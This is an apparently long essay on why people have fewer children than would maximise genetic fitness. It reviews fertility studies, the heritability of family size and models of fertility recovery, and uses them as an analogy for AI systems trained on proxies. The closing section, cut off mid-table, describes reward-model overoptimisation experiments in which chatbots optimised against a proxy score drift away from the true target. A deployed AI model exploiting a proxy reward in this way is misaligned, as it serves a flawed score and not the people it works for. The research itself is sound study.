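The best evidence of a human population near its optimal family size comes from the Dogon, millet farmers in Mali. Strassmann and Gillespie (2002) followed families over time instead of relying on mothers' memories, and counted the children who survived to age ten. They estimated that a woman would have the most surviving children, about four, if she gave birth 10.5 times. Eighty-three per cent of the women had between 7 and 13 births, a range in which the expected number of survivors was statistically indistinguishable from the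 maximum. Having three births fewer than the optimum would reduce a woman's expected number of survivors very little.

The Dogon seem to be unusual. Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, used surveys covering 101,195 mothers and 163,827 births in 27 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. After adjusting for the mother's height, education, wealth and other circumstances, they found that each additional birth lowered a child's odds of reaching age five by 14 per cent. Even so, women had far fewer births than would have maximised the number of surviving children. In Mali, the country with the highest child mortality in the sample, the estimated optimum was about 14 births for tall, educated, wealthy women in towns and about 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. The highest national average in the sample was 7.3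 births, in Niger.

Very large families are favoured even though each further birth substantially lowers children's chances of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that children in families of five have six-to-one odds of reaching age five, and that each further birth lowers every child's odds by 14 per cent.

| Births | Children who reach five | Children who die before five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
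| 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 12.3 |

The fitness-maximising number of births is 15. A mother who has 15 births instead of eight gains about two surviving children, but almost five more of her children die. Anyone who cared only about fitness would accept this, but hardly any parent would. With eight births she already has 74 per cent of the maximum number of surviving children, so comparing births alone (8 out of 15) understates how close she is to that maximum.

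The estimates of 14 and 19 are rough. Fewer than 5 per cent of the mothers had more than ten births, so the top of each curve is an extrapolation. The surveys also included only living mothers, so they missed children who died because their mothers had died in childbirth. Lawson and colleagues doubt that errors of this kind could explain the whole gap. They suspect that the limit is mainly the energy a mother's body needs to conceive and carry a child.

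In that case the gap is weak evidence of what these women wanted. Only 18 per cent of married women in the region were using modern contraception. Hunger, hard work and long breastfeeding all make conception less likely, whatever a woman intends. Much of the shortfall is due to limited ability rather than different aims.

The same caution applies when people do have the fitness-maximising number of children. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons argues that counting offspring is a poor way to find out what a mechanism is for. Fever may be an adaptation against infection, yet people with high fevers could have fewer children than people without, because only sick people have fevers. Conversely, a !Kung mother in the Kalahari might space her births at the fitness-maximising interval because carrying two small children hurts her back. If she had a pram, her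 behaviour would no longer match a fitness maximiser's.

### Albuquerque and Uppsala

People in industrial countries can feed more children than they have, and nearly all their children survive. If small families maximise fitness there, they must lead to more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than larger families do.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for the fitness-maximising number of children in interviews with about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They proposed that a moderate family would produce the most grandchildren, because a man with fewer children could invest more in each, and those children would then have more children themselves. Instead, men with more children had more grandchildren, with no optimum at a modest family size. The men averaged far fewer children than would have maximised their number of grandchildren. Those from smaller families had more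 education and higher incomes, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings. Ulrich Mueller found a similar result in 2001 among American military personnel and German physicians.

Those studies used samples that were not representative of whole populations, and followed descendants for only a generation or so. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had much better data for *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their recorded biological descendants born by the end of 2009.

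By then some descendants were pensioners and others were babies, so a simple headcount would have been misleading. The researchers estimated how many more children each descendant would have, and weighted this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. If *vᵢ* is the expected number of future children of descendant *i*, and *rᵢ* the relatedness, the person's estimated fitness is

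*F* = Σ *rᵢvᵢ*.

A five-year-old great-grandchild expected to have 1.9 children adds 1.9 × ⅛, or about 0.24. A daughter past childbearing age adds nothing herself, because her children already account for her contribution.

The original group had 1.7 children on average, or 2.3 among those who had any. Estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children and did not level off even in the largest families. The study therefore does not identify the fitness-maximising number. It shows only that this number was well above 1.7 and apparently larger than any family in the group.

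Goodman and colleagues also tested whether the number of children is a good stand-in for long-term fitness. The correlation was 0.84 for children and 0.97 for grandchildren, but only 0.73 for great-grandchildren, because many of them had not yet been born. Families who had their children young had more great-grandchildren by 2009. This head start need not last, because in a population where each couple has 1.7 children, a typical lineage's genetic contribution shrinks to about half in four generations. That takes 100 years if generations are 25 years long and 120 years if they are 30, so having children earlier only brings the decline forward.

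A straight-line relationship across families doesn't prove that a couple with two children would have had four times as many descendants if they had raised eight. Couples who raised eight may have been healthier, or keener on family life, and may have passed some of this on. The measure also leaves out nephews and nieces. But these problems would have to be very large to make 1.7 the fitness-maximising number. Researchers in the field now largely accept the result. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder concluded in 2016 that modern families are far smaller than any optimising model would predict. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, published in June 2026, models households as maximising their children's economic output. If the households in the model maximised the number of offspring instead, they would spend no time on education.

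### Fewer children of higher quality

Parents often say they would rather raise two children well than five badly. In the comments on So8res's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky defended this as a way of maximising fitness, since children from bad homes seem less likely to have children of their own. Rob Bensinger asked whether the best strategy might instead be to have many poor children with few options, and said that a real maximiser would at least find the idea tempting.

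Parents do face a trade-off between how many children they have and how well each one fares. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, found in two centuries of genealogies that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of a trade-off in three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But a large family can be bad for each child and still leave more survivors, as the table of births and deaths illustrates. A smaller family is fitter only if the gain to its children exceeds what the additional children would have contributed.

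In Uppsala, people whose parents had one or two children did better at school than people from families of seven or more, by a third of a standard deviation. They were also much more likely to go to university, and they earned more. Some of these advantages lasted into their grandchildren's generation. But people from the largest families had slightly higher long-term fitness per person, by 0.12 standard deviations. Having more children reduced each child's schooling and income, but the study detected no reduction in each child's long-term fitness.

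Tekofsky offered another version of the defence. A few Dutch families grew rich in the seventeenth century and are still rich, so perhaps parents concentrate their resources on one or two children in the hope of founding such a line. An average can hide rare successes, but we can calculate how large they would have to be. If a couple has two children instead of eight, each child must have four times the usual number of descendants on average to make up the difference. If a successful line had 100 times the usual number, about 3 per cent of children would have to found one, and lines that common would have stood out among 13,672 people. If only one child in a million founds such a line, it needs some three million times the usual number, and no rich Dutch family has come close to that in four centuries.

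A rich family can also have many children and still keep its wealth together. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found that competition between surviving siblings reduces their reproduction mainly where parents hand down land or livestock. In rural Ethiopia, for example, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children if their families inherited land, but brothers made little difference where the government had redistributed it. Parents in societies with inherited wealth have generally favoured an heir rather than having fewer children, and kept the others as spares in case the heir died. A fitness maximiser with a fortune could do the same today by having ten children and leaving everything to one.

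*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) offers an explanation for why people have fewer children than would maximise their fitness. It argues that hunter-gatherers had almost no wealth except food and the abilities of their own bodies. Eating well affected women's hormones so that they became pregnant more often, and training children in difficult skills helped them survive and reproduce. Money broke the first link, because ovaries don't respond to money as they do to food. But parents are still inclined to train their children, and a modern economy offers almost unlimited things to train them for. On this account, parents keep pursuing their children's success, a proxy for fitness, even though it no longer produces extra grandchildren.

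Other researchers put more weight on contraception, which separated sex from pregnancy, or on people copying the small families of those they admire. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several such theories, some of which treat small families as adaptive. The Uppsala data count against the idea that small families maximise long-term fitness, but they can't show which of the other mechanisms matters most.

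Part of the gap is unintended. Kaplan and colleagues point out that people who spend years on education and finding a partner often end up with fewer children than they wanted, because fertility declines with age. If a couple wanted three children and had one, only the difference between three and the number that would have maximised their fitness reflects their aims.

### Status, money and children

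In 1986 Daniel Vining called the relation between social and reproductive success the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. If people seek status because it used to bring descendants, high-status people should have the most children. Liu and Lummaa (2013) recount Vining's observation that in modern societies they do not.

*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that in many traditional societies, people with more food, land or livestock have more children, and that this holds especially for men. The results are mixed where people depend more on markets. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, finds that the number of children falls steadily as social position rises.

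Later research partly supports a link between wealth and number of children for men. Nettle and Pollet found in 2008 that British men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poor men were more often childless, while women with higher incomes had fewer. They also compared eight societies and found that wealth made the least difference to men's reproduction in industrial countries and the most in farming and herding societies where rich men had several wives. In Uppsala, too, children from wealthier homes, particularly sons, went on to have more children, but those children had no more children of their own than average.

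*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers tested at military conscription, which removes the effects of shared family background. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than brothers of average ability, and men in the highest had 0.14 more. Ability isn't the same as wealth, but here too most of the difference is at the bottom, where doing badly in life makes it harder for a man to become a father.

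The fitness-maximising number matters for how we read Vining's problem. Suppose one man could support four children and has 1.6, while a much richer man could support twelve and has two. The richer man has more children, so wealth predicts reproductive success. But he has only 17 per cent of the children he could support, while the poorer man has 40 per cent. To match that percentage, the richer man would need nearly five children. So if rich men have slightly more children than poor men, people still turn some of their resources into offspring, but they use most of the extra resources for other things.

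The numbers in that example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. In a welfare state, a poor couple can also raise many healthy children, so the fitness-maximising number may hardly depend on income. Wealthy parents may sincerely believe that extra children are harder for them to afford than for poorer parents. Lawson (2010) found that among British families, a third or later child seemed to cost better-educated and wealthier mothers the most, presumably because they expected to give it more.

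### Sperm and egg donation

A man can have children by donating sperm without having to support them, so the quality of each child's upbringing, housing and school fees don't explain why he wouldn't donate. Rejections may be part of the explanation, since sperm banks reportedly turn away most applicants, as mentioned earlier. Allan Pacey and colleagues followed some 11,700 men who applied to the Danish company Cryos in 2018 and 2019, and fewer than 4 per cent became donors whose samples the company released for use. But more than half withdrew or stopped replying, so the bank's standards were only part of the reason so few became donors.

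Law and professional rules also limit how many children an accepted donor can have. British clinics may use one man's sperm for at most ten families. If each family has one or two children, he would have perhaps 15, still several times what most men have. The United States has no national legal limit, though professional guidelines recommend a maximum for a given population size.

The payments to sperm donors are more revealing. British clinics may give a donor up to £45 a visit, and American banks commonly pay around $100 a sample. A man who wanted descendants above everything would pay to donate, and if sperm banks had many such men to choose from, they could charge a fee. They have to offer money instead, which suggests that for most suitable men, the prospect of a dozen extra children doesn't outweigh the inconvenience, the loss of privacy and the chance that one of those children will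 one day get in touch.

A few men do behave differently. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, who had fathered at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements in several countries, to stop donating sperm to new prospective parents. His case shows how many children one man could have, though not every man could have that many, because demand for donor sperm is limited. It also shows that limits on donation are not what keeps most men at two children, since most men never reach those limits.

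One commenter on So8res's post defended people who respect the limits, arguing that evading them cheats everyone else and that anyone who cared about descendants thousands of years from now would put the group's survival first. That could be right if fitness means the total number of copies of a person's genes, but not if it means their relative frequency, because a man gains on that measure whenever his children replace someone else's.

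Egg donation is a weaker test than sperm donation, because donors need hormone injections and a minor operation. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, suggested that it would be easier for women to persuade their male relatives to donate sperm. A woman's relatedness to her brother's child is ¼, half her relatedness to her own child. If her brother fathers ten children through a clinic, she gains as much inclusive fitness as she would from five of her own, and she only has to persuade him to donate. Women who wish they had time for a larger family do not seem to try this.

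### Whether power enlarges the shortfall

The studies measured different things, so their results can't go on a single scale. Side by side, they still show a pattern.

| Population | Estimated best | What people had |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung foragers | A birth about every four years | A birth about every four years |
| Dogon farmers | 10.5 births | 7 to 13 births for 83 per cent of women |
| Women in Mali | 14 to 19 births | Far fewer; no country in the survey averaged more than 7.3 |
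| Men in Albuquerque | No optimum at a modest family size | Mostly small families |
| People born in Uppsala | Above the observed range | 1.7 children |

In Mali, an average of 7.3 births is 38 to 52 per cent of the estimated best number, and it yields a larger share of the attainable survivors. In Sweden, the share of the best number is 21 per cent even if we set that number at only eight children, about the highest average recorded in a traditional population. The share seems to be smaller where people are richer and have more control over their fertility.

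But power is only one of the differences between a Dogon village and Uppsala. Swedish parents also face long schooling, few child deaths, distant relatives and children who do no useful work. Their surroundings have changed much faster than selection can act. A population could be exposed to something equally new without gaining any power. Symons gives the example of the Efe, who forage in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. About half the men smoked tobacco or cannabis. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, for enough to last them half a day. The heaviest smokers gave up food and goods, even though Efe men with more goods were more likely to obtain wives. They were sacrificing fitness for a proxy without having become any richer.

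Even the trade-off between quantity and quality varies with development. In the African surveys, each additional birth lowered a child's odds of survival by 11 per cent if the mother had no schooling and by 20 per cent if she had been to secondary school. The larger reduction gives educated women little reason to have small families, because when few children die, even a large fall in the odds of survival adds few deaths. If the odds are 100 to one, reducing them by 20 per cent causes one extra death among about 400 children.

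Researchers' expectations may also have biased the comparison. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists long assumed that people in rich countries were not maximising fitness, because so many had few or no children, and perhaps for that reason seldom studied them. The populations near the poor end of the comparison are few and small, and anthropologists chose them partly because they seemed likely to fit the theory.

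Lottery wins come closer to changing power alone. David Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish lottery players who won large sums with similar players who did not. Winning slightly raised the number of children men had and made no detectable difference for women, so extra money by itself doesn't appear to make people have fewer children. But a winner who has one more child has spent very little of his prize on descendants. He resembles Turner's coffee drinker at an income where he can buy all the coffee he wants. His family size falls as a share of the fitness-maximising number because the prize raised that number much more than it raised his family size.

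Comparisons between societies are also complicated because family size reveals people's preferences only if they have some control over it. A woman without contraception who has seven children might have wanted three or twelve, whereas a Swedish woman's two children are much better evidence of what she wanted. More power over reproduction may therefore create some of the divergence and expose the rest, and comparing family sizes cannot show how much it does of each.

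## Falling birth rates and the response of natural selection

Birth rates have fallen in every region of the world since 1950. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as part of a trend in which people's desires have only recently diverged from reproductive success and will probably diverge further with new technology. Others expect the gap to close because people who want few children pass on few copies of the genes that made them want few, which means selection should already be narrowing it.

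### Fewer births and more people

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates at each age held throughout her life. According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the world figure is 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration.

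Some fertility rates are far below replacement level. The EU's rate fell to 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Singapore's fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the ten years to 2025, and South Korea's is around 0.8 even after rising two years in a row. At Singapore's rate and without migration, each generation would be about two fifths the size of the one before.

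The world's population is still growing despite falling birth rates. The UN expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Most of the remaining growth is momentum from today's youthful age structure, to which the UN attributes 79 per cent of the increase up to 2054. If couples in a country switch from four children to two, its population keeps growing for decades, because the large generation already born has yet to have children, while the people dying of old age belong to a much smaller generation.

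The human population can grow even as people have a smaller share of the children they could have. Since 1990, the population has grown by nearly three billion, from about 5.3 billion, while births per woman have fallen by 30 per cent. Nobody knows the largest number of births the average woman could have had in 1990 or could have now, but unless that number has also fallen, the share achieved is down by at least 30 per cent. A higher proportion of children now survive, but the same would be true of a fitness maximiser's children.

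The UN may be revising its figures too slowly. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue in an August 2026 paper that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, as Aris reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They put the replacement rate nearer 2.2 births per woman than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries, and expect the world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. In 37 countries with recent data, parents had 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

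Their paper also complicates the idea that wealth drives the decline. Birth rates are now falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* notes that fertility is higher in Europe than in Thailand, and higher in Tokyo than in Mexico City or Bogotá. If more power makes people have fewer children, that power is probably control over conception, which is cheap, rather than income.

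### Selection on the desire for children

Shoshannah Tekofsky argued in the comments under So8res's post that natural selection will correct for the effect of contraception. Sex drive used to be a very good proxy for offspring, so there was little selection pressure for a separate and equally strong wish for children. Contraception broke that connection, so selection now acts on the wish itself. In Tekofsky's view, within a few generations the people alive will be descendants of those who wanted children regardless. On this view, humans are partway through being retrained.

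Another commenter, tailcalled, agreed that humans should eventually aim directly at genetic fitness, unless something like an AI catastrophe intervenes first, because people who aim at it more pass on more genes. But tailcalled added that such people are a small minority at present, so humans today mostly don't maximise fitness. Tekofsky cautioned that natural selection would need a few generations in a constant environment to retrain humans, and she didn't expect the environment to stay constant that long at the current rate of technological progress.

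Animal breeders have a formula for how fast a correction of this kind can go:

*R* = *h*²*S*.

*S* is the selection differential, the amount by which the parents of the next generation exceed their own generation's average. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. *R* is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next if the environment stays the same. If a farmer breeds only from cattle 50 kilograms heavier than the herd's average, and weight has a heritability of 0.3, the calves should grow up to be 15 kilograms heavier than the old average.

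With family size, no farmer is needed. Take a hundred couples who have 1.5 children on average.

| Children per couple | Couples | Children in these families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

The average couple has 1.5 children, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.27, because large families contain more children and childless couples contribute none. The difference, *S*, is 0.77. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation should average 0.23 more children per couple, or 1.73. At that pace the population gets back to 2.1 in 2.6 generations, which is 78 years if a generation lasts 30. With a heritability of 0.4 it takes 59 years, and with 0.2 it takes 117.

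The selection differential for family size always equals the variance in family size divided by the average. This is the covariance term in Price's equation when the trait is the number of offspring itself. If every couple had two children, there would be no differences in family size for selection to act on. Selection is fastest where many people are childless and a few have large families.

### Where the heritability comes from

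*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews the evidence for heritabilities of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4. Much of it comes from twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins have more similar family sizes, genes are probably part of the reason. Among Danish women born before the country's birth rate fell, heritability was close to zero, as we would expect if selection had long since removed most of the genetic variation in fertility. During the fall it reached 0.4 to 0.5. People's genes had not changed, but genetic differences that had hardly mattered when most couples did not limit their family size began to matter once people could choose how many children to have.

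For Tekofsky's argument to hold, the wish for children must be heritable, not just the number of children people have. An American study that Collins and Page cite found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desired, ideal and expected family sizes, so selection seems able to act on that wish.

Other evidence suggests a slower response. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015, by comparing unrelated people, that common genetic variants account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children. The method misses rare variants, so the true figure is probably higher, but a heritability of 0.1 would lengthen the 78 years in the example to 235. Heritability also varies by place and time. Collins and Page mention evidence that different genes may affect the number of children people have in different countries.

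Simple correlations between parents and children are harder to interpret, because families pass on religion, money and habits as well as genes. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites a late nineteenth-century study that found a correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes of 0.21 among long-married British aristocrats and 0.04 in a broader sample of the upper classes. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after adjusting for social background, the link halved between women born in the late 1920s and the generation born in the 1960s. This decline fits poorly with the expectation that inheritance will become the main influence on family size as people gain more choice.

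### Models of recovery and decline

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, published in 2014 by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, presents two models that separate what people would prefer from how they live. In these models, 80 per cent of the population starts with an inherited preference for few children. In the first model, these people have large families anyway because they copy the lifestyles around them, all of which involve large families. Once a small-family lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and births collapse. But the minority who prefer large families even when they know the alternative keep having them, and their descendants eventually make up most of the population.

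This can happen quickly. Suppose the 80 per cent have 1.5 children per couple, the other 20 per cent have 3, and every child keeps its parents' preference. The large-family group grows to a third of the population after one generation, half after two and 80 per cent after four. Over those four generations, the average rises from 1.8 children per couple to 2.7.

Their second model lets new lifestyles keep appearing and some children disagree with their parents. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* reports that births still recover, but not to their original level. Fertility stays low only if the culture keeps producing new small-family lifestyles at a high rate, because each one loses its effect as the people who resist it multiply.

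Collins and Page put inheritance into the UN's own forecasting method. In the UN's model, a country that has completed its decline drifts around a fixed long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3, a generation of six five-year steps and a Poisson distribution of family sizes. For a Poisson distribution the variance equals the average, so *S* is exactly 1. Each five-year step therefore adds

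0.3 × 1 / 6 = 0.05

births per woman, plus or minus random variation, whatever the current level. By the end of the century the world's rate is 2.21, where the UN's method gave 1.82, and the population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Europe's rate reaches 2.46 and North America's 2.67.

We can apply the same rule to today's figures to see how long recovery would take if nothing else pushed births up or down.

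| | Births per woman | Years to reach 2.1 if *h*² = 0.2 | If *h*² = 0.3 | If *h*² = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1.34 | 114 | 76 | 57 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 185 | 123 | 92 |
| South Korea | about 0.8 | 195 | 130 | 98 |

A recovery in births per woman would not undo the population decline that preceded it. With a heritability of 0.3 and no migration, births per woman in Singapore would take about four generations to recover, and by then each generation would be only a seventh the size of today's.

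Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, dispute that a recovery has to come at all. They count women only, so that a rate of 1 means replacement. A high-fertility type has *F*ₕ daughters, which is more than 1, and a low-fertility type has fewer than 1. A daughter of the high type stays in it with probability *p*. If nobody moves in the other direction, the high type shrinks, and eventually everyone disappears, whenever

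*p* × *F*ₕ < 1.

A group whose women have three children each, or about 1.5 daughters, therefore has to keep more than two thirds of those daughters in the group to grow. Similarly, tailcalled remarked that if careful upbringing improves fitness at all today, it probably does so by persuading children to want children too.

Arenberg and colleagues also work through an example in which daughters can switch type in either direction. High-type women have 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom stay high type, while low-type women have 0.33 daughters, 25 per cent of whom become high type. Their equations imply that the population settles at about three quarters high type and shrinks by 1.3 per cent a generation. If 85 per cent of high-type women's daughters stayed high type instead, the population would grow by nearly 4 per cent a generation. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes are correlated in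 both cases, so we can't tell from the correlation whether a population is growing or shrinking.

The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about children who don't take after their parents. In the breeder's equation, their fertility falls back towards the current population average, which has risen since the last generation, so each gain is kept. In Arenberg and colleagues' simplest model, it falls back to a fixed low rate, however common large families have become. Genes behave more like the breeder's equation, and religions or lifestyles more like the simplest model. Arenberg and colleagues accept that their fixed probabilities don't fit standard genetics, but they give further examples in which the population still shrinks, including some where the probabilities depend on how common each type is.

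They also object that in Collins and Page's model, only inheritance can change how many children people want. Such a model predicts a steady rise in fertility in low-fertility countries, which has not happened over the past half-century. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or lifestyles, and concede that new ones are plausible.

The survey data support Arenberg and colleagues on this point. They compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had had by the age of 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. The number fell in all but two countries. In India they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and the number fell in every group. Religious Americans have larger families than other Americans, but both groups' families shrank by about 20 per cent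 between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. The proportion of Americans who call themselves religious also dropped, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

A few groups do pass the test. Among the Amish, the traditionalist Christian farmers of North America, the figures are usually put at about six children per woman, with about 85 per cent of the children staying in the community. At those rates, a hundred women leave 255 daughters inside the community, and a population of 400,000 would reach eight billion in ten or eleven generations, or about three centuries. Long before that, land would run short and most members would have to live in some other way. Nobody knows whether they would still have six children or still stay.

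### What selection is favouring now

If selection is raising fertility, it may be acting on traits other than the desire for children. Collins and Page list other candidates, such as conscientiousness, the ability to attract a partner and physiology, and cite evidence that selection is currently acting on the ages at which women first give birth and reach menopause. One of Cannell's commenters suggested that men who forget to use condoms are probably leaving more descendants.

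Natural selection can raise fertility through different traits, and technology can cancel the effect of some of them. A tendency to forget condoms stops raising fertility once people use contraceptives they don't have to remember, several of which already exist. The effect of a strong wish for children is much harder to cancel, because people who have that wish will use new technology to satisfy it.

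Geneticists can observe some of this selection directly. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with long schooling had fewer children, and that the population's average score on those variants had been falling by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take about a thousand years. The direction of selection also varies between places. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* contrasts the higher fertility of more able Swedish men, mentioned earlier, with fears that less able people are outbreeding others. Selection is responding to local schools, jobs and welfare systems, and its direction may reverse when those change.

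### The speed of selection and the speed of technology

*Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement level. Twelve years later, the EU recorded its lowest birth rate yet. The recovery may still come, but the low rate is what we would expect if selection is pushing fertility up and something stronger is pushing it down.

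Collins and Page's rule adds 0.01 births per woman a year. Between 1990 and 2024 the world's fertility rate fell by about 0.03 births per woman a year, and Singapore's has lately been falling by almost 0.04. These falls already include any increase from selection, so other forces must have lowered birth rates by even more. Much of the world's decline happened in countries that were only beginning to have small families, where Collins and Page don't apply their rule. That exclusion doesn't cover Singapore, where families were very small long before 2015.

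Forecasting errors are also as large as the predicted effect of selection. Collins and Page projected a population of 11.3 billion in 2100 without the inheritance of fertility, and including it added 1.1 billion over eight decades. The UN now expects 10.2 billion, which is 1.1 billion below their starting point, after only a few years of lower birth figures than expected.

Collins and Page argue that natural selection will eventually push birth rates back up. People in rich countries already have nearly complete control over conception, almost all their children survive, and women work nearly as much as men. The families that are still growing want children despite these conditions, so a new influence would have to be of a different kind to keep births down. Collins and Page suggest one possibility, virtual reality so attractive that people lose interest in one another's company.

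Nobody can rule out a series of such inventions, and selection needs a generation to respond to each. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, a little over two generations ago. At 0.3 births per generation, selection has had time since then to add about two thirds of a child. If people become vastly more powerful within another two generations, they will still have nearly the same desires as today, so the forecast has to be based on those desires. If it takes two thousand years, today's desires are a poor guide, and tailcalled's prediction becomes much more plausible. Longer lives would slow selection further, because its pace depends on the length of a generation. Another of Cannell's commenters argued that people could resist selection this weak if they disliked its direction.

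Thomas Kwa, replying to Tekofsky under So8res's post, accepted that people who want many children might become a majority if the environment stabilized, but doubted that this helps with AI, because there might be no further selection. Selection can make this change in humans because childless people die and other people's children replace them, whereas an AI system that its developers no longer control is not trained further.

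### Evidence from the coming decades

A rise in births would not by itself show that natural selection is reversing the decline in birth rates. American women went from just over two births each in the late 1930s to more than three and a half in 1957, far too quickly for selection to be the cause. Better evidence would be a slow rise in completed family size across many low-fertility countries with different policies, concentrated among people whose parents and grandparents had large families. If selection is raising birth rates, genetic variants associated with wanting children should also become more common, and twin studies should keep finding that the wish is heritable.

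The other side should expect each generation to have smaller families than the last, even among descendants of large families. It should also expect either more children to leave high-fertility communities or those communities to fall below replacement themselves. If the EU's fertility rate is still 1.3 births per woman in 2055, a generation from now, then either heritability was much lower than 0.3 or new influences cancelled a gain of about 0.3 births per woman. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether people from large families still had more children than others of their generation, preferably in studies of twins or adopted children.

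A recovery to replacement fertility would also leave most of the shortfall in place, because two children are a small share of what a healthy couple could raise. Fertility rising by 0.3 children per generation would take about six centuries to go from 2.1 to eight. In that time, artificial wombs or cheap surrogacy might increase the number of children a couple could have faster than selection increases the number they actually have.

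Even a complete recovery in births would not settle the case of parents who replace their children's DNA. Selection can't have prepared people to refuse a treatment that doesn't exist yet, because until someone offers it, those who would refuse and those who would accept have equally large families. The same was true of people who wanted children and people who only wanted sex before contraception existed.

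Natural selection would begin to favour refusing the treatment when it went on sale, and Arenberg and colleagues' condition applies again. Suppose families who keep their DNA have 1.2 daughters each. If a tenth of those daughters choose the treatment for their own children, the group that keeps its DNA still grows by 8 per cent a generation. If a fifth do, the group shrinks by 4 per cent a generation and human DNA slowly disappears, even though there may still be many children.

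## Experiments that optimise AI systems harder for a proxy

Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that resemble rerunning human history with the same desires and more power. They train a system on an imperfect proxy for a chosen target, then increase the system's abilities or the intensity of the optimisation step by step. They score the target separately, so they can check whether results at low power would have predicted results at high power.

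### A gold score and an imperfect copy

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for people's preferences. Asking people about enough answers to see where this goes wrong would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

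They put pressure on the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so a larger *n* means more pressure. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the chatbot itself. In both cases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the answers have moved from their original distribution. It starts at zero, and for best-of-*n* sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score closely followed

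*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

for reinforcement learning. *R* is the gain in gold score over the original chatbot, in standard deviations. Roughly speaking, *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation undoes it. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from.

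Suppose that *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 in best-of-*n* sampling. The attainable best is the highest gold score among the same *n* answers, which we can calculate if gold scores follow a bell curve.

| Answers to choose from | Gold score | Attainable best | Shortfall | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 54 per cent |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 40 per cent |
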